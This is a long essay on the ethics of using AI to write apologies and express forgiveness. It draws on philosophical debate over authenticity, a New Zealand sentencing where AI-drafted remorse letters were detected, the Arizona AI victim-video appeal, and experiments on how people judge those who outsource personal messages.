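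Jamie may have been dishonest, since Kia might not know that ChatGPT helped write the apology. But Battisti thinks she might still be unhappy if Jamie told her. He compares Jamie to a student who takes a cheat sheet into an exam. The student hides it, but that isn't the main thing wrong with using it.

Or Jamie may have been lazy. But some people are so good at making up after a quarrel that it takes them hardly any effort, and we don't think worse of them. Working with ChatGPT can also take as much effort as another person would put into arguing without help.

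The third explanation is that Jamie lacks commitment to the relationship. That may be true of some people who do this, but an insecure partner who usually runs away from arguments might turn to ChatGPT because the relationship matters to them.

These replies show that each of the three faults is absent from some version of the case, but not that every version shares a fourth. Someone could hold that Jamie's conduct is wrong when it is deceitful, lazy or uncaring, but that an open, hard-working and devoted Jamie does nothing wrong by using ChatGPT. Battisti's argument works only if we feel that something is still missing in that last case. In the ordinary case, where Kia doesn't know Jamie used ChatGPT, the concealment may well be the worst fault.

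What Battisti thinks is missing is second-person authenticity, which the other person in the relationship assesses. He gives two necessary conditions:

- **(a)** The agent is the author of the action, which includes going through the thinking and feeling required to bring it about.
- **(b)** The action is consistent with the agent's practical identity, that is, with the patterns of thinking, behaving and reacting that the partner has come to know.

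Battisti doubts that anyone could identify a "true self", let alone demand one of a partner, and neither condition mentions it. If a normally sober man gets drunk and makes inappropriate jokes, he is the author of the jokes, but his partner may not recognise him in them, so he fails condition (b). The conditions still allow people to change. If shy Anthony takes acting classes and becomes more outgoing, his partner Tamara can follow the change, or at least understand why he made it.

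On this view, authenticity matters morally because partners have two kinds of obligations to each other, and one kind must be fulfilled personally. Suppose a man has agreed to mow the lawn, but he is slow and leaves marks in the soil, so he pays a gardener to do it. His partner gets a better lawn and has no complaint. Mowing the lawn is an outcome-based obligation, which means it only matters that someone does it adequately. When her sister dies, he pays a psychologist to console her because he isn't good at comforting people either. The psychologist may do it better, but she wants him to do it. Consoling her is an authenticity-based obligation, which he has to fulfill himself.

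Battisti allows that helping a partner study for an exam may be just a task for one couple and a personal duty for another, because partners' obligations depend on what they can reasonably expect of each other. But he thinks many people would consider resolving a quarrel and seeking forgiveness personal duties.

### A perfect imitation

In the original case, Jamie fails condition (b) because the Jamie Kia knows could not have written those messages. Better software would fix this, so Battisti changes the case. Jamie now uploads every conversation the couple has had, and ChatGPT writes as Jamie really would. The messages now fit the person Kia knows, so Jamie no longer fails (b), but Battisti holds that the apology still fails because Jamie does not meet (a). Jamie copied and checked the messages without thinking about how to structure the apology, what to tell Kia or which ideas to include.

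Battisti adds that Kia could not perceive such a message as coming from the person she chose to be with. Taken literally, this is wrong, because she would perceive a perfect imitation that way. He must mean that she could not do so if she knew how Jamie had produced it. So Kia's assessment can be mistaken, and it is about something Jamie did or didn't do.

One reason for Kia to care is that a model fitted to Jamie's old messages would write the same apology whether Jamie was sorry or not. She can therefore learn very little from the message about what Jamie understands. Battisti similarly writes that the couple need to find out whether their bond is intact, and that generated messages make this harder. But this can't be the full explanation, because Kia might have other evidence, as the speaker in Bennett's example had plenty of evidence that his friend was sorry.

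Bennett thinks that people usually express their feelings through ready-made forms from their culture, and that the feelings are no less genuine for it. So on his own account, if Jamie is full of remorse and uses ChatGPT's words to express it, Kia may well be able to go back to normal without compromising herself. She can also hold Jamie to any promise in the message, even one that Jamie barely read before sending.

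The difficulty is that the person's remorse and the message may concern different things. Suppose Jamie and Kia's quarrel began at dinner with Kia's parents, and ChatGPT writes, "I made fun of your job in front of them because I was jealous." Jamie thought the quarrel was about arriving late, but sends the message because the sentence sounds right. Jamie is sincerely sorry for being late, but nobody has actually made the confession of jealousy that Kia receives.

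An unusually large part of an apology consists of decisions about what the wrong was, why it was wrong, how serious it was and what will happen next. When Jamie has ChatGPT write the apology, ChatGPT makes some of these decisions, so it is partly Jamie's representative. Imitating Jamie doesn't avoid this, because even if a model correctly predicts that Jamie would confess to jealousy, Jamie hasn't yet confessed.

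Suppose Jamie reads the sentence and realises, with some shame, that it is true. Jamie has then done much of the thinking and feeling that Battisti asks for, but only after ChatGPT wrote the words. This process still brought about the action, as condition (a) requires, if the action is sending the apology and Jamie would have deleted the sentence had it been false. The condition seems to exclude the case because the words came first, but it is hard to see why Kia should care about the order.

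*Rights and Duties of Apology* (Cohen 2024) gives an example that supports the same conclusion. A wrongdoer fills a private journal with remorse but never contacts the victim. The victim finds and reads it, the wrongdoer finds out, and the victim learns that the wrongdoer knows. Cohen insists that an apology must be an interaction, so remorse alone is not enough, even if the victim knows about it. But he thinks these events do much of what a standard apology does. In Battisti's variant, Jamie delivers an excellent message without facing up to the past. That seems a worse omission than that of the journal's writer, who fully faced up to the past but delivered nothing.

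### Writing it together

In *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us* (2025), the philosopher Andrea Lavazza shares Battisti's ethical concern but thinks Battisti has picked too passive a user. He argues that reflective use, with a degree of co-authorship, may support authenticity between partners. In his version of the case, Jamie keeps refining the prompt until the message seems right, and then edits it. Jamie may become aware of having been at a loss, and may find words for Kia in the drafts that would not have come otherwise.

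Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, agrees that this Jamie is more involved. His objection is that Kia can't tell who contributed what, so she can't properly assess whether Jamie has met the two conditions. Nor does she know whether the relationship could manage without outside help. Some uses avoid the problem because they leave ChatGPT with no share in the authorship. It may translate for couples who don't share a first language, correct typos, or tell Jamie that Kia might misunderstand a sentence. (Battisti acknowledges using ChatGPT for language support in both of his papers.)

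This answer gives disclosure a larger role than it had in his first paper. If the trouble with co-writing is that Kia can't separate Jamie's part from ChatGPT's, Jamie could show her the whole exchange, including the prompts, the drafts and everything Jamie crossed out. This wouldn't make the apology any better if Jamie had only pasted and sent it, but it would let Kia distinguish that case from the one Lavazza describes. Few people would want to receive an apology with its drafts attached, though, and Kia might feel that she was being asked to grade Jamie's work.

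Battisti also concedes to Lavazza that Kia may postpone her judgment and see whether Jamie learns to apologise better, in which case co-writing could be a step towards meeting the obligation later. Lavazza seems to accept that if Jamie turns out to have learned nothing, Kia might consider the obligation unfulfilled. This fits well with Bennett's remark that someone who has apologised is on probation. Kia would watch Jamie's behaviour after a handwritten apology too, but after a co-written one she would also watch for whether Jamie can ever say such things unaided.

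Lavazza's other argument comes from Kant, for whom an action has moral worth when the agent does it because they recognize it as a duty, however little they want to do it. If Jamie turns to ChatGPT because Kia deserves an apology, Jamie acts from a good will, and that seems admirable.

Battisti replies that authenticity has little to do with following one's inclinations. An arrogant man who never apologises may owe his partner an apology, and he has to give it himself, however much he dislikes doing so. Battisti also invokes Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". Jamie can write a plain apology alone but needs ChatGPT to write a more persuasive one, so Jamie has a duty to give only the plain one. Battisti notes the objection that Jamie can give the better one because ChatGPT is available. He responds that this kind of "can" doesn't count if the obligation is authenticity-based, but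 his disagreement with Lavazza is about whether ChatGPT's help is compatible with that obligation.

Battisti's own example of the bereaved partner offers a simpler reply. The man who hires the psychologist might do it entirely from duty, knowing that he is bad at comforting people and wanting his partner to have the best. His motive may have full moral worth in Kant's sense, but she is still waiting for him to console her. Battisti's point is about what Kia has received, which Kant's idea about how to judge Jamie does not address.

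Lavazza also appeals to the theory of the extended mind, on which tools outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. He suggests that cases like Jamie's might no longer look problematic if people could one day consult a language model directly through a brain implant. Battisti sets this aside as speculative. Even with such an implant, though, the model could supply a confession that had never crossed its user's mind, and the implant would not make that confession any truer. The usual example of an extended mind is a notebook, which contains only what its owner put there.

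### A friend, a card and someone who can't find the words

People have always asked friends what to say after a quarrel, and few of us think that wrong. Battisti distinguishes two kinds of help. In the first, a friend asks questions that lead Jamie to understand the argument and Jamie's own feelings, and Battisti sees nothing wrong with using ChatGPT in the same way. In the second, the friend reads Kia's messages and tells Jamie what to reply. Battisti accepts that this has the same fault as using ChatGPT to write the reply, and he suggests that we reconsider whether such help is innocent.

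*ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing* (Weirich, 2023) mentions a teenager whose mother writes an apology for them. The recipient could understandably feel let down. But direct advice isn't always a substitute for remorse. Suppose a friend tells Jamie, "She doesn't care that you were late, she cares that you laughed at her." The most important idea in the apology then comes from the friend, but if Jamie sees that the friend is right, the apology is better for it and nothing seems to be missing. It would be different if the friend had written the message and Jamie had just sent it.

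Battisti also notes that friends may be busy, bad at this sort of thing, or unwilling to help, whereas ChatGPT is always available and rarely objects. A person can also easily start by asking it a question and end up with a complete draft. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, observe that language models draft and advise without clearly signalling when delegation has become substitution.

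Greeting cards are harder for Battisti to explain. A card that says "I'm so sorry" can be a decent apology for forgetting a lunch, even though a stranger wrote the words for thousands of buyers. The Bullshit Machines' *Lesson 14 Authenticity* explains that the words of a speech act don't have to be new. The Common Reader's *Writing is Like Making Love* reports that a speaker named Thomson drew on Battisti to argue that letting a language model write a birthday card undermines the sender's authenticity. If that is because the sender didn't write the words, the same objection applies to every card with a printed message.

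A greeting card's printed apology is acceptable because everyone knows the sender didn't write it. The recipient credits the sender only for remembering, choosing and signing the card. The printed text also doesn't mention the particular wrong, so for anything serious the sender has to add a few lines by hand, and those lines make up most of the apology. ChatGPT writes those lines too. Until recently, a detailed account of a wrong was good evidence that the person apologising had thought about it, and Kia will probably still read the message that way.

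An apology can also fall short when the sender wrote it themselves. Weirich imagines someone who writes a love letter, breaks up with its recipient, and later sends the same letter to a new partner. The sender wrote the letter, but not with the new partner in mind. Reusing an old apology would have the same defect. Weirich concludes that producing the words is often part of the act, so writing a thank-you note is already a way of being grateful.

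Some people know what they are sorry for but can't put it into words. Weirich defends their use of ChatGPT on two grounds. First, much of what we say to each other already follows social scripts, and a taboo on using one openly is unfair to neurodivergent people who find explicit scripts easier. Second, asking for help may itself be an act of care when someone feels unable to express themselves as the other person deserves.

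Suppose a woman who lost much of her speech to a stroke has wronged her brother, and an assistant offers her sentences for an apology one at a time. She rejects the first four with growing impatience and accepts the fifth, which names what has kept her awake. She composed none of the apology, but she made every decision in it. A rule that apologisers must find their own words would exclude her apology as well as that of the Jamie who pastes and sends, while a rule that they must do their own deciding would exclude only Jamie's. Battisti might well agree, since his condition (a) covers thinking and feeling but not typing. He might instead class the assistant as a co-author, but her brother knows about the stroke and could watch her choose.

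### When someone else can apologise

None of these people had anyone apologise in their place, though companies often do this. In June 2024 David Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, appeared before a US congressional subcommittee investigating the company's safety record. He stood up, turned to the families of people killed in Boeing crashes, and apologised for "the grief we have caused". Cohen argues that this was Boeing apologising, whether or not it was a good apology, because the company's norms empowered Calhoun to speak for it.

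Cohen holds that a company acts only through its members, so if nobody could apologise for Boeing, Boeing could never apologise. An individual adult rarely needs someone else to apologise for them. Appointing someone to apologise doesn't by itself make the apology sincere. For Cohen, Calhoun's apparent remorse is at least part of Boeing's remorse, but a full account of Boeing's remorse would be a complicated set of statements about the company's members. The apology could therefore be insincere if Calhoun were secretly delighted by the deaths, if most shareholders didn't care about safety, or if factory workers were taking bets on how many passengers would die.

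Nobody asks whether Calhoun wrote his own statement. The head of a company can have aides write an apology, and could probably have ChatGPT write it, provided that someone with authority decides what the company is admitting and what it will do about it. Boeing could also change its rules to authorise an AI delegate to issue apologies. But on Cohen's view the apology would still need human members who were sorry, and if they were, the AI would be announcing their remorse for them, much as a press officer does.

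The other objections to outsourced words still apply to institutions to some extent. After a shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University sent its own students a letter about community and inclusion that ChatGPT had written. So many people were upset that the administration apologised. Weirich points out that university staff normally start such a letter by finding similar ones and adapting them, which is not very different from using ChatGPT. The students may have cared more about whether anyone at the university had thought about them than about who wrote the letter.

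Speaking for another individual is harder to justify. Cohen discusses Terrance Lavin, who wrote a long newspaper article about a killing his great-great-grandfather, a policeman, committed in New York in 1889. Lavin told Cohen he had not apologised for it because he thought it "impertinent to apologize for our ancestor's actions". His ancestor had never appointed him to speak on his behalf, and Lavin himself had done nothing wrong.

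A living couple could make such an appointment. The obligations Battisti describes depend on what partners reasonably expect of each other, so Jamie and Kia might agree that their AI delegates will smooth over forgotten errands and late arrivals. Kia would then know what a message from Jamie's delegate meant, and she could still complain to Jamie if he kept forgetting errands. Such an agreement would help much less with the remark about her job. It could make Jamie answerable for what the delegate wrote, but if Bennett is right, until Jamie is sorry, Kia can't put the matter behind her without some compromise.

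## Remorse and forgiveness expressed through AI in court

A judge who reads an offender's letter of apology before sentencing uses it differently from Kia, as evidence of the offender's state of mind. The offender didn't wrong the judge, and they have no relationship to repair. LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* explains that remorse is a mitigating factor under New Zealand's Sentencing Act 2002, so a judge who believes that an offender is sorry can shorten the sentence. The judge needs to know how much the letter shows about the offender's remorse, even if the offender also owes the victims an apology in person.

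### The arsonist's letters

In February 2026 Judge Tom Gilbert sentenced Michae Ngaire Win, 37, in the Christchurch District Court after she pleaded guilty to arson, burglary, common assault and resisting police. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*, she burned down her rented house in June 2024. She ran a rope from the fireplace to piles of clothing, set fire to the clothes and lay down on her bed, then broke a window to escape when the heat became unbearable. That October she pushed a police officer and spat in a paramedic's face. In January 2025 she bit an officer, who had to spend two months on light duties.

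Win's lawyer, Cindy Lee, told the court that Win had written two letters of apology, one to the judge and one for the victims. Landymore, in *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop*, quotes Gilbert's reply from the transcript. Out of curiosity, Gilbert had asked two AI tools to "draft me a letter for a judge expressing remorse for my offending". It then became obvious to him that AI had generated Win's letters, with "tweaks around the edges". Win admitted that she had used AI to help. LawFuel reports that the texts matched almost word for word, but Gilbert didn't claim so close a match in his remarks.

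Gilbert mentioned neither the fire nor the bite in the request. If the answers looked like Win's letters, most of what she sent would have suited almost any offender. That seems a more serious weakness than the use of AI, because people can also write generic letters without it.

Gilbert called AI "a good tool", said he didn't think poorly of Win for using it, and pointed out that some people are better with words than others. But he said that using it to draft an apology "undermines the sentiments", and that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" in judging whether remorse is genuine. The prosecutor, Jade Lancaster, accepted that Win might still be remorseful, though she seems to have minded that the software had spared Win the effort of writing.

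Gilbert started from a prison term of 45 months. He took off 15% for the guilty pleas, 20% for Win's background and mental health, and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. Lee had asked for 10% for remorse. That would have left 24.75 months, about ten weeks less, but still too long for the home detention Lee wanted. New Zealand law generally allows home detention only in place of prison terms of two years or less.

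Nothing Gilbert said shows that Win would have got 10%, and avoided those ten weeks, if she had written the letters herself. He thought even 5% might be "reasonably generous", and there was little other evidence of remorse. Win had offered to pay reparation, but a police prosecutor said she had saved nothing towards it since pleading guilty in March 2025. Gilbert ordered her to pay $3,000 and put the cost of rebuilding the house at $500,000 or more.

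### How much a letter can show

Suppose half of all defendants are remorseful, and 80% of the remorseful ones hand in a moving letter. Let q be the share of unremorseful defendants who hand in an equally moving one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a defendant who hands in such a letter is remorseful is 0.8 / (0.8 + q). For a defendant who doesn't, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1 − q).

| Unremorseful defendants with a moving letter (q) | Chance of remorse, given a letter | Chance of remorse, given no letter |
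|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a defendant is remorseful, and that 80% of remorseful defendants would produce a letter like the one submitted. If 10% of unremorseful defendants would also produce one, the letter should raise the judge's estimate to 89%. If 80% of them would, the estimate should stay at 50%. These numbers are invented, but the letter's value as evidence always depends on how much more likely a remorseful defendant is to produce it than an unremorseful one. If software lets anyone produce such a letter in seconds, that difference nearly disappears.

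A letter with no weight is not evidence against remorse, and "does not really take me anywhere" fairly describes the bottom row. The use of AI would count against Win only if unremorseful defendants used it more than remorseful ones do. Perhaps they do, since someone who is sorry has more to say without help. But a remorseful person who writes badly also has a good reason to use it.

AI should help some remorseful defendants produce a moving letter when they couldn't have done so alone. Suppose it raises the share of remorseful defendants with such a letter from 80% to 95%, while q, the share among unremorseful defendants, rises to 80%. A letter would then raise the estimated chance that a defendant is remorseful only from 50% to 54%, but not having one would lower it to 20%. Defendants would need a letter mainly to avoid being thought unremorseful.

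Detail about the harm was probably better evidence of remorse than the effort of writing a letter, as with Jamie's apology to Kia. Lancaster's worry suggests that letters used to be convincing because they were hard work, but effort distinguishes defendants who are sorry only if the others won't make it, and most people would give up an afternoon to get out of prison ten weeks earlier. A language model can now supply the detail as well. Given the police summary and the victims' statements, it would have mentioned the officer's two months on light duties. Gilbert could recognise Win's letters because they were generic, but the next defendant's may not be.

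### Lawyers, mothers and people who write badly

Lee told Gilbert that some defendants can't find the right words and have to look for help. She had a point, since an unremorseful defendant can also hand in a letter written by a lawyer or a mother. Long before ChatGPT, a good letter was partly evidence that the defendant had an attentive lawyer or an educated family. AI makes the letter less informative, but it also removes some of the unfairness by helping defendants who have neither.

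For a judge, the advantage of human helpers is that they usually talk to the defendant. A lawyer who asks, "What would you say to the officer you bit?" and gets a shrug has reason to doubt the defendant's remorse, and must not knowingly mislead the court. The tools Gilbert tried produced a letter with no information about the offender. The advantage is smaller with a mother, who might write whatever would keep her daughter out of prison. A chatbot could also interview a defendant first and draft only from the answers, which would help people who write poorly without inventing remorse for them. A judge who refused all such help would put defendants with less schooling at a disadvantage.

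The judge would still have to know how the defendant had used the chatbot. LawFuel notes that many lawyers already ask clients to write these letters by hand, but anyone can copy out generated text. Its better suggestion is that clients explain to their lawyer, in their own words, why the letter reflects their feelings. A judge could ask for the same explanation in court, though this too would favour articulate defendants, and a frightened person might do badly in front of a full courtroom.

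Judges also have evidence of remorse besides offenders' letters. Esarona Lologa, who killed five people by setting fire to the Loafers Lodge hostel in Wellington, gave the judge a letter of remorse, but Newstalk ZB reported that the writer of his pre-sentence report found no remorse or insight in him. In a school arson case summarised by the District Court of New Zealand (2019), the defendant admitted the offence immediately, cooperated with the prosecution and attended restorative justice, a process that brings offenders together with the people they have harmed. SunLive's *Man jailed for setting fire to ex’s house* describes an offender who made a payment for emotional harm as well as writing letters.

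Insincere defendants will find other evidence of remorse, such as a payment, harder to produce than a letter, so courts will probably rely on it more as letters become less persuasive. But this evidence has biases too. Payments favor rich defendants, who can easily pay without being sorry, over poor defendants who are sorry but may be unable to pay.

### A dead man's statement

At a sentencing hearing in Arizona in May 2025, Christopher Pelkey's family played an AI video in which his likeness spoke to his killer, Gabriel Paul Horcasitas. Horcasitas had shot Pelkey at a red light in November 2021, after Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's vehicle. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that the family played the video after nine relatives and friends had told the judge what the killing had done to them.

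Michigan Public's *Family shows AI video of slain victim as an impact statement* (2025), an NPR story, explains how the video was made. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had collected 48 statements from people who knew him but couldn't write her own. She didn't want to tell Horcasitas that she forgave him because, she said, "I'm not there yet." But she felt certain that her brother would have forgiven him, and she found his words easy to write. Her husband and a business partner animated her script with several AI tools, using Pelkey's funeral photo and a video about four and a half minutes long. The likeness introduced itself as an AI version of Pelkey, told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

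Wales chose what to express and wrote the script, and the software only delivered it with Pelkey's face and voice. In Goffman's terms, the software was the animator and Wales was the author, but the video presented Pelkey as the principal, the person whose views the words express. An actor who resembled Pelkey and read the same script would have raised much the same problem.

Judge Todd Lang told the family that he loved the video, called it genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". He said they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", and that although the family had asked for the maximum sentence, he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for it. He then gave Horcasitas ten and a half years for manslaughter, where prosecutors had asked for nine. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) explains that this was both the standard term and the longest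 available, because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors.

The message of forgiveness came before a longer sentence than the nine years the prosecution wanted. It is hard to say what the message contributed, because it might have softened the judge or made him feel the loss more strongly. However, Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, said in Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that his client would serve less time overall than the state had sought, because Lang let a second sentence, for endangerment, run at the same time.

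The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction on 30 September 2026 but threw out the manslaughter sentence. The judges conceded that the record didn't show precisely how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it played a role. In passages quoted by Bot Mutiny, they wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice. They did not object to the video's real footage of Pelkey. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors have appealed to the state's Supreme Court, so the ruling may not stand.

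Nobody had hidden the use of AI, but according to Brown's summary of the ruling in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026), disclosing this didn't cure the problem, because the video still presented statements imagined by Wales as coming from Pelkey. Whether the court knew who had written the words mattered more, and the two sides disagreed about that. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that the video never disclosed who wrote them. The state and the family argued that the words were clearly credited to Wales, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026).

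Reller also argued that the same words would have carried less authority if a relative had read them aloud. That is plausible, but the case offers little evidence for it beyond Lang's remarks. Before the appeal, Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in legal cases, told NPR that she saw no major legal or ethical issues, partly because the audience was a judge and not a jury, but Lang's reaction makes that reason less reassuring.

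### Forgiving for someone else

Horcasitas wronged Wales too, by taking her brother from her, and she can forgive him for that, but that doesn't mean she can forgive him for what he did to Pelkey. If a burglar robs two neighbours, neither can forgive him for robbing the other, however close they are.

The best counterexample is a money debt. If Horcasitas had owed Pelkey $500, the executor of Pelkey's estate might have been able to forgive the debt, because forgiving a debt only means giving up a claim, and the claim passes to the estate. Forgiving a wrong normally also means that the victim stops resenting it, or at least resolves not to hold it against the wrongdoer any longer, and an executor can't do that for the victim. A society could perhaps let relatives release a killer from whatever he owed the dead, but Wales's family didn't want that and had asked for the maximum sentence.

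If Pelkey had left a letter forgiving in advance anyone who might kill him, Wales could have read it out as his messenger. He did leave something in writing, which his brother read at the hearing, and the state argued that the video was consistent with it. But he presumably wrote it before he met Horcasitas, so at most it supports Wales's opinion of his character.

Her opinion may well be right, since she knew him all his life and says his mantra was to love God and love others. Lamm objected in ABC15's *Defense attorney appeals after AI video used in court sentencing* that the family was "putting words in his mouth", since nobody could know what he would have said. That objection makes the problem sound like a lack of information, as if a good enough guess would solve it.

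An accurate guess that Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas does not mean that he did. Wales's own feelings show why. When she said "I'm not there yet", she left open that she might forgive Horcasitas later. Suppose she will do so in 2035, and a digital twin of her correctly predicts this today. She still hasn't forgiven him today, and a video in which she seems to do so would be false. Pelkey also can never ratify the script, as Ines could ratify her delegate's apology when she came down from the hills.

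It isn't even clear what an accurate guess at Pelkey's forgiveness would describe. If he had survived to tell the court that he forgave Horcasitas, he would have been forgiving a man who had wounded him. Being killed is a greater wrong, and its victim can't ordinarily consider it afterwards and decide whether to forgive. Wales and her brother would perhaps disagree, because the video ends with "See you on the other side". On their beliefs Pelkey may already have forgiven Horcasitas, but a court can't base a sentence on that.

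In the lines that reporters quoted, Pelkey's likeness says that it believes in forgiveness but never says "I forgive you". Spoken in the first person and with Pelkey's face, the words still sounded to Judge Lang like an act of forgiveness. If Wales had said in her own voice that her brother believed in forgiving people and that she thought he would have forgiven Horcasitas, she would have been giving evidence about his character, and the defence could have questioned how much it showed.

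The video also helped Wales and her son, regardless of whose forgiveness it expressed. Wales told NPR that making it was part of her healing and gave her the strength to look at photographs of her brother again, and that the video let her teenage son hear his uncle say goodbye.

If the ruling stands, Wales is prepared to read the script herself at the new hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*. Reading it aloud would at least make clear that she is the one speaking. A different method could have helped more in Win's case, because Win was in court and Gilbert could have looked for better evidence of whether she was sorry. Her letters were weak evidence, but he could have learned more by questioning her or by seeing whether she put money aside for her victims. Pelkey was dead, so no living person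 held the attitude that the video expressed, and more evidence about him could only strengthen the guess that he would have forgiven Horcasitas.

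## Experiments on outsourced vows, love letters and apologies

Judge Gilbert told Win that he didn't think poorly of her for using AI. Participants in experiments tend to be harder on people who use it for personal messages. Psychologists have measured how much this hurts the sender's reputation and have begun to explain why.

### From dinner recipes to wedding vows

In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) report six preregistered studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used tools such as ChatGPT. Some tasks were practical, such as writing computer code, a daily schedule or a dinner recipe. Others were "socio-relational", including apology notes, love letters, a marriage proposal and wedding vows. According to an earlier version of the paper, the studies also looked at whether the person used AI as a tool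 or gave it the whole job, and whether they acknowledged using it.

Participants saw people who outsourced personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. They were far less critical of using AI for practical tasks. They also thought less of the outsourced work. Collins says in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that good writing didn't protect the sender's reputation. According to the University of Kent's summary of the research, people thought worse of AI users even when they finished the task themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it.

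Even a modest contribution from AI can be unwelcome. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant who learned that AI had written 30% of a letter of encouragement commented, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice".

The finding about honesty supports Battisti's view that concealment isn't the only thing wrong with Jamie's message to Kia. Laziness and lack of commitment are harder to rule out, because Battisti could stipulate that Jamie was hard-working and devoted, but participants had to infer what the sender was like. Claessens and colleagues found that participants took the saved effort as a sign that the words were less the sender's own and that the sender cared less about the task. So the studies mostly concern senders whose motives are open to doubt, and provide little evidence about whether Kia would still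 miss something if she were certain of Jamie's devotion.

Participants seem to have minded people using ChatGPT mainly where they expected effort to show something about the relationship. Saving effort alone can't explain their reaction, because getting a recipe from ChatGPT also saves effort, and using ChatGPT did not consistently damage people's reputations across all the tasks.

### Thanks, apologies, boasts and blame

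Readers might rate the sender of an AI-assisted apology lower because they see using AI as a bad sign about the sender, or only because they see the apology as weaker evidence of good character. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tried to tell these explanations apart by including messages that make the sender look bad even without AI, such as one blaming a friend. Using AI should lower the ratings of these senders too if it is itself a bad sign. If it only weakens the evidence, it should not lower their ratings and might even raise them.

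Participants imagined that they and a friend called John had worked together on a neighbourhood fair, and that people at a community meeting had harshly criticised the plan. John then sent a text message in which he either apologised for the changes he had suggested or blamed the participant for theirs. Some participants also saw a label stating that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI".

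In the first study, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person (w) and a cold person (c) would be to communicate as John did. The researchers combined these ratings into a score, w/(w + c). A score near 1 means the message strongly suggests a warm sender, a score near 0 means it strongly suggests a cold one, and 0.5 means it suggests neither.

Without a label, the apology averaged 0.75 and the blame 0.39. With a label, both averaged 0.50, so readers learned little about John from a labelled apology. The scores come from rating scales, though, and aren't literal probabilities.

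The second study, with 280 people, added messages in which John thanked the participant or boasted about his own part in a successful fair. Participants rated his warmth from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

Both falls were statistically significant, but neither rise was. The change for blame wasn't significant on its own in the first study either. Khadpe and colleagues write that AI assistance makes a person who blames someone seem less cold, but these results don't establish that. They do establish that the label affects blame differently from apologies. The results for blame are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.35 to a rise of about 0.63, so a fall like the one for apologies is very unlikely. The label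 also reduced the difference in warmth between the John who apologised and the John who blamed, from 1.75 points to 0.53, which is hard to explain if readers simply held the use of AI against him.

They did think him less competent, rating him 4.09 on average with a label and 4.70 without. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, about half of the reasons people gave (73 of 145) were that he needed help finding the words. Only 11 mentioned laziness and 9 a lack of regard for the recipient. This is a much kinder view than the British participants took. Perhaps people more readily excuse a friend who gets help with part of a short text than a groom who gets help with his vows. Asking people for an explanation may also have prompted them to think of a charitable one.

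The study had no version in which John sent nothing. He might get less credit for an apology with an AI label than for one without it, but still more than for silence, which was the alternative for Ines's delegate on Saturday afternoon. Jamie could have written to Kia unaided, so the comparison with an unlabelled apology is the right one for Jamie.

### When nobody mentions AI

ChatGPT had written all of John's messages, including the unlabelled ones, and readers still found the unlabelled apology warm. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) examined what people assume when nobody tells them how a message was written. They asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you message, a nanny's application, an analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT had written every email, so within each scenario only the information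 about its source varied.

One group read that Alex had written the email word by word, and another that a chatbot had generated all of it. A third read that it could be either, and a fourth read nothing about its source, as in ordinary life. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence, which the researchers combined into a standardised score with an average of about zero.

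| What participants knew about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing about its source | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is very large for a psychology experiment (d = 1.69, where 0.8 is conventionally large). Yet people who knew nothing about the source thought as well of Alex as those who believed Alex had written every word.

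The group who knew it could be either did become a little more critical. If their impression was a weighted average of the impressions in the two certain groups, they put the chance that a chatbot had written the email at (0.39 − 0.13)/(0.39 + 0.94), or roughly 19%. Zhu and Molnar consider this naive, because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But the 46% includes people who had a chatbot tidy up a single email, whereas the alternative in the experiment was that a chatbot had generated the whole message. A guess of 19% may have been fair in late 2024, when the experiment took place. The fourth group do look naive, since they seem not to have considered that a chatbot might have written the email.

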